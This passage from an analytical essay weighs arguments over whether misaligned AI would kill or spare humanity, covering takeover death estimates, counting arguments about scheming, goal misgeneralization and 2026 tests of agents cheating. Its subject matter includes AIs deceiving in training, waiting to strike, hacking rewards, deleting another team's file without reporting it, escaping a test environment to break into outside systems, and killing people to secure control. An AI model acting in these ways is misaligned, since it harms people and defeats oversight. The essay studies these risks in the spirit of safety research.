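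People pose the greatest danger to an AI while it is still fairly weak. Christiano accepts that killing most people might then be the easiest way for it to win. Later, he thinks, an AI could use less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to less than one in a billion. Shulman added that several superintelligent AI guards for every person would use little energy compared with human bodies. If they are right, Soares's point about rivals applies mainly to the period when an AI can kill everyone but can't yet guard them.

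That period could be enough. One reader of Greenblatt's notes argued that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity would have good reason to release a deadly virus as soon as it had enough robots to manage without people. Greenblatt was less sure, because human coups often kill few people, and killing large numbers early might only provoke resistance to an AI that was steadily gaining control. Other readers answered that coup leaders want a population to rule, while an AI might not.

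Philosophers have had a similar disagreement about "AI survival stories", the ways humanity might survive powerful AI. Rory Svarc objected that AIs could want power without wanting it enough to seek human extinction. Countries seek power too, but they don't destroy every rival, and they may place at least a modest value on the welfare of people elsewhere. Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne are sympathetic to this but point out that countries also deter one another, and humanity may be unable to deter a vastly more powerful AI. But an AI would also have less reason to kill people for its own safety if they were too weak to deter it.

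Cappelen and colleagues also suggest that conflict would be more likely if people treated AIs badly, for instance by constantly destroying and replacing them. Such treatment would make people more dangerous to an AI without changing how much sunlight they use. Their argument requires only that instrumental convergence lower the chance that alignment succeeds by a few percentage points.

### Whether trade could save people

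An AI with no concern for people might still spare them in exchange for something. The usual reason for hope is the law of comparative advantage, which shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. On their own, the more productive country needs 26 hours of labor and the other needs 50. If the more productive country makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 hot dogs, it needs only 25 hours and the other needs only 45.

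But the law of comparative advantage compares trading with not trading, and an AI could also take what people have. If it can produce more with the Earth's sunlight than people can offer in return, it gains more by taking the sunlight than by trading. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work wasn't always worth the price of their hay.

One reader replied in the comments that taking things by force has drawbacks. People would fight back, the AI would have to overcome laws and norms against killing, and other AIs might stop trusting it. These drawbacks could easily outweigh the value of the atoms in human bodies. They would be much smaller for an AI that could kill everyone at once before anyone realized what was happening, which is the case Yudkowsky has in mind.

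An AI might also spare humans because someone else would reward it for doing so. It might one day meet aliens who would give it something in exchange for living humans. A stranger proposal, which *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) traces to a message Rolf Nelson posted in 2007, relies on simulations. A civilization that kept control of its AIs could simulate other AIs that wrongly believed they had defeated their makers, then reward the ones that behaved kindly. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation might spare people just in case. This is a form of *acausal trade*, in which agents who can't communicate cooperate by predicting each other's actions.

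Soares doubts that such ideas will save anyone. One reader of Greenblatt's notes compared them to Pascal's wager with several gods who want different things. Some buyers might want humans to live freely, while others might prefer an unchanging copy for study. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would record people's brains and sell the recordings to aliens, but he doesn't think people have this in mind when they ask why an AI wouldn't leave them alone.

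### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt tries to put numbers on all this. His 2025 notes assume that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power. He estimates that about half of the people then alive would die on average, and that the chance of human extinction is around 25%. He counts people as dead if an AI rewires their minds, or copies them into a computer, in a way they wouldn't accept on reflection. Extinction means that the takeover causes every human to die within 300 years. His estimates for each cause are:

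| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| A desire to kill or transform people | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 25% of people on average | 5% |

The estimate for industrial expansion depends on whether AIs have any motive to keep people alive. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance of at least a small motive, and about a 20% chance that a small one isn't enough. He thinks it could fail because of impatience or competition, or because an AI never gets around to something it barely cares about, as often happens with people. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is sufficient. He raises the odds of survival a little because an AI might care much more about keeping people alive, or might not want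 to expand quickly.

A small motive to spare people would do much less to prevent the other kinds of death. If killing people greatly improved an AI's chance of winning, the AI would have to care about them a great deal to hold back.

Much of Greenblatt's optimism comes from trade. In a later comment, he gave a 35% chance that AIs would intrinsically care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive, and a 75% chance that trade would give them a motive to do so, as long as they took that kind of trade seriously and nobody offered more for a different outcome. If these were independent, the chance of at least one motive would be 84%, close to his original figure. For someone who gave trade no weight, that chance would be 35%, and the chance of a small but sufficient motive would fall from about 70% to 28%. Greenblatt had also become somewhat less optimistic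 by then, putting the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity at perhaps 35%.

Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative, and others who consider the same factors reach very different estimates. One commenter on the notes gave at most a 10 to 15% chance that AIs would have even a small reason to keep people alive. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another online supplement to their book, that AI is "overwhelmingly more likely" to kill everyone.

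### No concern, or a little of the wrong kind

Since sparing humans would take so few of an AI's resources, much of the disagreement is about whether its concern for people would be zero or just small. In an exchange reprinted in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024), Christiano argues that humans collectively spend more than a millionth of their resources on what weaker creatures want, and he sees no good reason to be confident that AIs would care a million times less. Minds with many messy preferences have many chances to include a slightly kind one, and neither evolution nor training would put much pressure on them to lose a preference that takes almost no resources to satisfy. How well this argument applies to AIs depends on how training shapes them.

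Soares replies that the right kind of concern might be rare even if some kind of concern is common. He can imagine spending $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them become creatures who understood friendship. People who care about fish might therefore change them, and an AI that cared about people might change them too. It would also have to decide what satisfying someone's preferences means, such as whether satisfying a baby's preferences includes letting the baby grow up.

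An AI's slight concern for humans could even lead to something worse than death, and one reader of Yudkowsky's post complained that people who find such concern reassuring seldom mention this. Greenblatt expects that an AI with very little concern might boil the oceans while keeping people alive in shelters. He thinks preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, but keeping people only as computer simulations might take around a trillionth.

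Christiano replied to Soares that someone who tries to help another creature and finds that it hates the proposed help will normally try something else. Soares worried about a more gradual process, in which people agreed to each change but ended up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. Still, the exchange moved Soares somewhat toward expecting that an AI would keep people around and warp them rather than kill them. Christiano thought the difference between living people and stored brain scans mattered if an AI would devote only a trillionth of its resources to humanity, but he didn't think anyone would have to die if it devoted a billionth.

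## Whether training gives AI systems goals unrelated to humans

Premise 3 assumes that an AI's target could fall anywhere in outcome space, without regard to people. But an AI gets its goals from training. Developers start with a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called *parameters*. They train it with *gradient descent*, which repeatedly changes the parameters slightly to reduce the network's errors or raise its reward. Whether the resulting goals have anything to do with people depends on which networks this process tends to produce.

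### A forecast that failed

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) criticizes an argument about *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue some other goal later. As Joe Carlsmith set it out in a long report, the argument is that an AI that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to score well in training. A schemer can score well with almost any long-term goal, because behaving well for now would serve nearly all of them. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce one. If this is right, we can learn very little about an AI's real goal from its good behavior in training.

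Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning predicts something false. Researchers trained a network to add two numbers between 0 and 9,999, using only 992 of the 100 million possible problems, and it learned to solve problems it hadn't seen. Counting functions predicts that the network would instead *overfit*, meaning it would memorize the 992 answers and fail at nearly everything else. If a function is a complete table that gives each problem one of the 19,999 possible answers, then among the functions that get all 992 right, the share that also get at least half of the other problems right is about one in a number with 185 million digits.

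Many researchers once expected any network with more parameters than training examples to overfit. Larger networks can represent more bad functions, so counting those functions also implies that larger networks should do worse on new problems. Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually do better.

Networks can also represent the bad functions. The computer scientist Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to do well on their training examples and badly on others. These networks got nearly everything right in training but less than 53% right on new examples, where guessing would get 50%. Ordinary gradient descent found a network that got 98.5% right, even though many of the bad ones had similar parameters.

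Belrose and Pope argue that both counting arguments fail because they rely on the principle of indifference. They conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously in future AIs is perhaps 0.1% or less.

### What one failure shows

Carlsmith replied that a reasonable forecast can turn out wrong. Suppose we know only that Bob ate out on Saturday in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Carlsmith would put a substantial probability on Chinese. We then learn that Bob played golf the week before, when he could choose from 1,000 movie theaters, 100 golf courses and one escape room. Counting would have favored a movie, but Carlsmith doesn't think the golf outing should change our guess about the restaurant much.

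Learning that Bob played golf should somewhat change our estimate of the chance that he ate Chinese food. Suppose we start out undecided between two theories. Either Bob picks at random from all the places available, or he first picks a type of place, with each of the three types equally likely. The chance that he ate Chinese food is then 62%. Golf is more than three times as likely under the second theory, so learning that he played it reduces the chance of Chinese food to 46%. Further surprises of this kind would bring that chance closer to one third, but not below.

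So Belrose and Pope are right that a failed count should make us trust similar counts less, particularly those about the same training process. But distrusting a count doesn't justify an estimate of 0.1%. That would require evidence that training actively works against schemers, which Carlsmith says he would find much more interesting than a debate about the principle of indifference. He also finds a "hazy" argument more persuasive than the strict one above. In the hazy version, it is enough that there seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer. The possibility then deserves substantial weight until somebody explains why training would avoid it.

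### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, objects that Belrose and Pope counted functions when they should have counted parameter settings. Gradient descent adjusts parameters, and many different settings can produce the same function. Simple functions tend to have more of these settings, so counting each function once gives simple ones too little weight.

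As a simplified example, suppose a program has 1,000 bits of memory. Storing the training answers in a table takes 600 bits and leaves 400 free to be anything, so 2⁴⁰⁰ programs use a table. A rule that produces the same answers takes only 100 bits and leaves 900 free, so 2⁹⁰⁰ programs use the rule. They outnumber the programs with a table by about 10¹⁵⁰ to 1, even though the programs with a table can behave in many more ways on new problems. Counting programs therefore correctly predicts that networks will generalize.

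On this view, the failed forecast is a reason to count parameter settings, weighted by how likely training is to reach them. But Hubinger doesn't think anyone understands real networks well enough to do this effectively. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay also asked what counting still adds once simplicity determines the weights. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost all possible guesses about its bias are wrong, yet we can be confident that it lands heads about 60% of the time.

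### What gradient descent favors

Researchers know that gradient descent favors simple functions in some sense, but they don't know exactly which sense. Carlsmith finds discussions of simplicity "often problematically vague" about both what the word means and how training selects for it. Simplicity could mean that an algorithm can be written in little code. It could also mean smoothness, since networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little.

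These meanings can point in different directions when applied to goals. A reader of Belrose and Pope's essay argued that an instruction to pursue whatever is stored in a certain place is shorter than an instruction to pursue helpfulness. It leaves the contents of that place free, so many more programs fit it. But a schemer also needs to plan ahead and deceive people, and this takes extra code. If g is the number of bits needed to specify a goal that is good for people, and s is the number of extra bits that scheming needs, then in this simple model:

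**schemers ÷ non-schemers ≈ 2^(g − s)**

If g is 60 bits and s is 50, schemers are favored by about 1,000 to 1. If g is 40 and s is still 50, non-schemers are favored by the same margin. Nobody can estimate g or s to within ten bits.

The same reader argued that an AI powerful enough to be dangerous must already be able to plan and deceive, so scheming might need little extra code. By similar reasoning, an AI that understands people well already has a detailed idea of what they want, so a goal that refers to that idea might also need little extra code. This could make such a goal easier to find in training, although knowing what people want doesn't make an AI want it too.

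Belrose and Pope think the preference for smooth functions counts against scheming, because a schemer has to change its behavior dramatically when it notices subtle signs that it could escape. Carlsmith answers that a schemer pursues the same goal before and after it notices those signs, so scheming doesn't obviously violate whatever preference makes networks generalize. Hubinger points to Sleeper Agents, in which his team deliberately trained language models to behave deceptively. Further training removed the deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones. This is evidence that large models can keep such behavior once they have it, but not that ordinary training would produce it.

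Belrose and Pope also claim that deep learning is strongly biased toward networks that generalize as people want, since it wouldn't be economically useful otherwise. A commenter found this misleading because gradient descent has no access to what people want. According to the commenter, people have become fairly good at predicting how networks will generalize, and when a network does something they don't like, they collect more varied data and try again. If the commenter is right, deep learning's success depends partly on people noticing and correcting failures, which a capable schemer would try to prevent.

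### Whether an AI has a goal to count

Belrose and Pope doubt that AIs have the kind of goals these arguments count. They see a goal as a summary of how a system behaves, and expect training to produce many habits that depend on context rather than a goal stored in a separate place.

Even a system with an explicit objective might not pursue it in every possible way. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital program that asks a language model for treatment plans, predicts each one's risk of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest risk. Picking the best of 1,000 plans applies about 10 bits of optimization power. They expect that choosing from far more plans would lead to strange results, such as having staff constantly clean the operating room and never operate. They don't expect the program to pick a plan to blackmail the hospital's managers, because the part that scores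 plans learned from ordinary medical records and wouldn't rate blackmail especially highly. Patients who needed surgery could still die, so the example is more reassuring about takeover than about harm.

Belrose and Pope make a similar point about frogs. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots, since either habit would feed it equally well in its normal surroundings. Belrose and Pope answer that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave appropriately in the situations they are likely to meet, which is easier than determining which of the two a frog snaps at. They think AI training has the same task.

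One reader found this hard to reconcile with birth rates, which have fallen to 0.78 children per woman in South Korea. People now have choices their ancestors never had, and an AI that became much more powerful than it was in training would also have new choices. The distinction between flies and black dots starts to matter when some black dots are not flies.

### A coin at the end of the level

In the early 2020s, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so running right earned the same reward as seeking the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, they found that the agent had learned to run right instead of the intended goal of seeking the coin.

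According to a reader of Belrose and Pope's essay, putting the coin in a random place in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to fix the problem. The reader thought this was evidence against the simplest counting argument. A vast number of strange rules would also have fit the altered levels, such as seeking the coin only when it was somewhere it had appeared during training. The agent instead learned to seek the coin wherever it was, presumably because that rule was simpler.

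The fix worked because the researchers knew what the agent had confused with the coin. Designers who don't know which features coincide in training can't easily separate them. Another reader pointed out that the CoinRun agent was far too simple to scheme. During training, a schemer that wanted to run right would collect the coin wherever it was placed, so adding altered levels wouldn't reveal or correct its goal.

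### Targets made from human data

CoinRun has no people in it, but developers train language models mostly on human writing. Gyges thinks this alone makes random placement a bad description of AI goals. The nearest thing to a mind drawn at random is an untrained network with random parameters, which produces only noise. Developers then train it on human writing, to do things people want done. Given how much data current methods need, Gyges suspects it would be harder to build an intelligent system without giving it a lot of information about human values.

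Yudkowsky has written that if we consider every mind that a trillion bits could describe, any claim about all minds has two to the trillionth power chances to be false. Gyges accepts that strange and hostile minds are possible but argues that most possible minds have almost no chance of ever existing. New AIs tend to resemble earlier ones, and people can study each before building the next. Gyges also finds it odd that defenders of Yudkowsky's argument rely on instrumental convergence, a pattern among possible minds that makes AI dangerous, without looking for patterns that might make it safer.

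Gyges concedes that some training objectives, such as those in pure mathematics, contain little or nothing about human values, and that a system trained only on these would probably be hard to guide. Gyges also concedes that some values that concern people are bad for them. Negative utilitarianism, for example, prioritizes reducing suffering, and one could take it to recommend a world with nobody in it. A target can therefore be closely related to people and still lie outside the human-compatible region.

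Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a similar case using the behavior of real AIs. The three co-founded Mechanize, an AI company whose work, critics say, will destroy the world. They discuss six kinds of misbehavior that Yudkowsky and Soares cite as evidence that AIs have alien drives, including blackmail, cheating at programming tasks, extreme flattery and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and his co-authors reply that Hitler was a person, and that the other behaviors are recognizably human too.

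They also think evolution is a poor guide to what training will produce. Evolution can change only an animal's genes, which contain none of what it learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a network directly. They consider training a network closer to how a child learns. For example, someone who grows up in a culture that condemns lending money at interest will very likely come to condemn it too.

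If Barnett and his co-authors are right, AI goals aren't random with respect to people, and the simplest form of premise 3 fails, but people could still be in danger. A commenter on the essay called the argument about alien preferences a red herring, because a single human who became superintelligent could also cause a disaster. Barnett and his co-authors note that the harmful behavior is rare. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a response to the essay, interprets them as expecting safety research to succeed, not as calling it unnecessary.

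### Whether imitation makes a mind human

Defenders reply that training on human data can make an AI act like a person without giving it a person's motives, just as a sober actor can play a drunk convincingly. Barnett and colleagues quote Yudkowsky and Soares as saying that an AI's friendly words are "just not very much evidence about its internal state", because developers trained it repeatedly until it said such things. Yudkowsky and Soares think many different goals could lead an AI to enjoy playing a friendly role, and that most of those goals would have terrible results if a powerful AI pursued them as far as it could.

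Barnett and his co-authors answer that one could say this about anybody. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, and there may be more possible goals that involve poisoning the cookies than goals that involve kindness. We don't take that possibility seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

The comparison with a colleague is a fair criticism of counting motives. But we also trust the colleague because we know a lot about other people, who share the same biology and rarely poison each other. We know much less about what goes on inside an AI, and the AI, unlike the colleague, was selected from millions of candidates for seeming friendly.

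How much we can learn from good behavior depends on how an AI with hidden goals would act. If it revealed them in one conversation out of 10,000, the chance of a million conversations without revealing them would be about 1 in 10⁴³. If it acted on them only when it was sure to win, it would never reveal them before then, and a billion good conversations would be no evidence of whether it had them. Barnett and his co-authors consider the theory that an AI would wait like this unfalsifiable because it fits any behavior we could observe today. A commenter replied that a risk can follow logically from what very capable systems could do, even if weaker ones can't yet do it. Researchers could test the theory without waiting for a takeover, by studying what happens inside a network or by looking for less careful deception in weaker models.

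### How today's agents treat limits and other people

AI agents now do long tasks on their own, and developers increasingly train them with reinforcement learning that rewards results. Researchers can therefore look for an early form of the problem that defenders of the argument predict, in which an agent achieves what its reward measures and disregards everything else.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which a security startup launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. Some of the results are:

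| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Deleting the file served the task, so the agent didn't need to have anything against the other team. This is a small version of the budget example, in which an AI takes what others need because its goal doesn't include their needs.

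One model cheats nearly 80 times as often as another, and even Google's own models differ by a factor of almost eight. These differences are evidence against the idea that training hardly matters. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, write that a mature AI's preferences are vanishingly unlikely to match ours "no matter how it was trained". A defender of their claim can correctly answer that the test measures behavior, and that a model could cheat less without caring more about people. But most people's safety depends on what AIs do, and these results suggest that developers have a lot of influence over that, at least for now.

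Training can also spread bad behavior. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes an August study by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. It also reports that in July a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company that was an obstacle to their goal rather than part of it.

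The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has looked for cheating in its own evaluations. It counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit, and it didn't prompt any model to cheat. An automated monitor reads each attempt and may miss some cases, so the institute treats its figures as lower bounds. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol would raise concerns about a prohibited action and then carry it out anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions for itself. These models evidently understood the limits but gave them too little weight. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that AI models also attacked "real people and organizations" during the institute's tests.

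An agent's surroundings can greatly change its behavior. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. The habit also carried over to a new problem, where 70% of agents that had seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen none. A low rate of cheating by an agent working alone may therefore be a poor guide to how a large group of them would behave.

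### From weak optimizers to strong ones

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes situations. The cheating does show that current training can produce agents that give too little weight to rules and to other people's interests. But an agent might be careless about deleting someone's file and still object strongly to killing everyone. Gray Swan's results don't measure how often any of these models would choose a lethal plan that worked.

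Low rates are also less reassuring under more optimization. Suppose an agent cheats in 0.8% of its attempts at a task, cheating always earns the top score, and the scoring can't detect it. If a developer runs the agent 500 times and keeps the highest-scoring result, that result has a 98% chance of involving cheating. This takes only about 9 bits of selection and doesn't make the agent itself more likely to cheat.

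Testing can't easily rule out rarer behavior. To be 95% confident that an agent does something in fewer than one in a million runs, researchers would need about three million runs in which it never happens. Even then, 20 bits of steering could be enough to make the behavior likely. The runs would also have to resemble the situations that matter, and no test can safely give an AI a real chance to take over the world. AISI warns that more capable models may find ways of cheating that do more harm and are harder to detect, so the consequences could grow even if models cheat no more often.

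Yudkowsky and Soares think AI differs from other technologies because developers can test their methods only while an AI is too weak to kill everyone, but the methods have to work the first time it is strong enough. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is a wide range between powerless and unstoppable. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world. They expect AIs to pass through this range gradually, giving developers time to find and fix problems, as happened between GPT-1 and GPT-5. The two sides disagree partly about how fast AIs will pass through the range, and partly about whether an AI within it would reveal its goals or wait until it was stronger.
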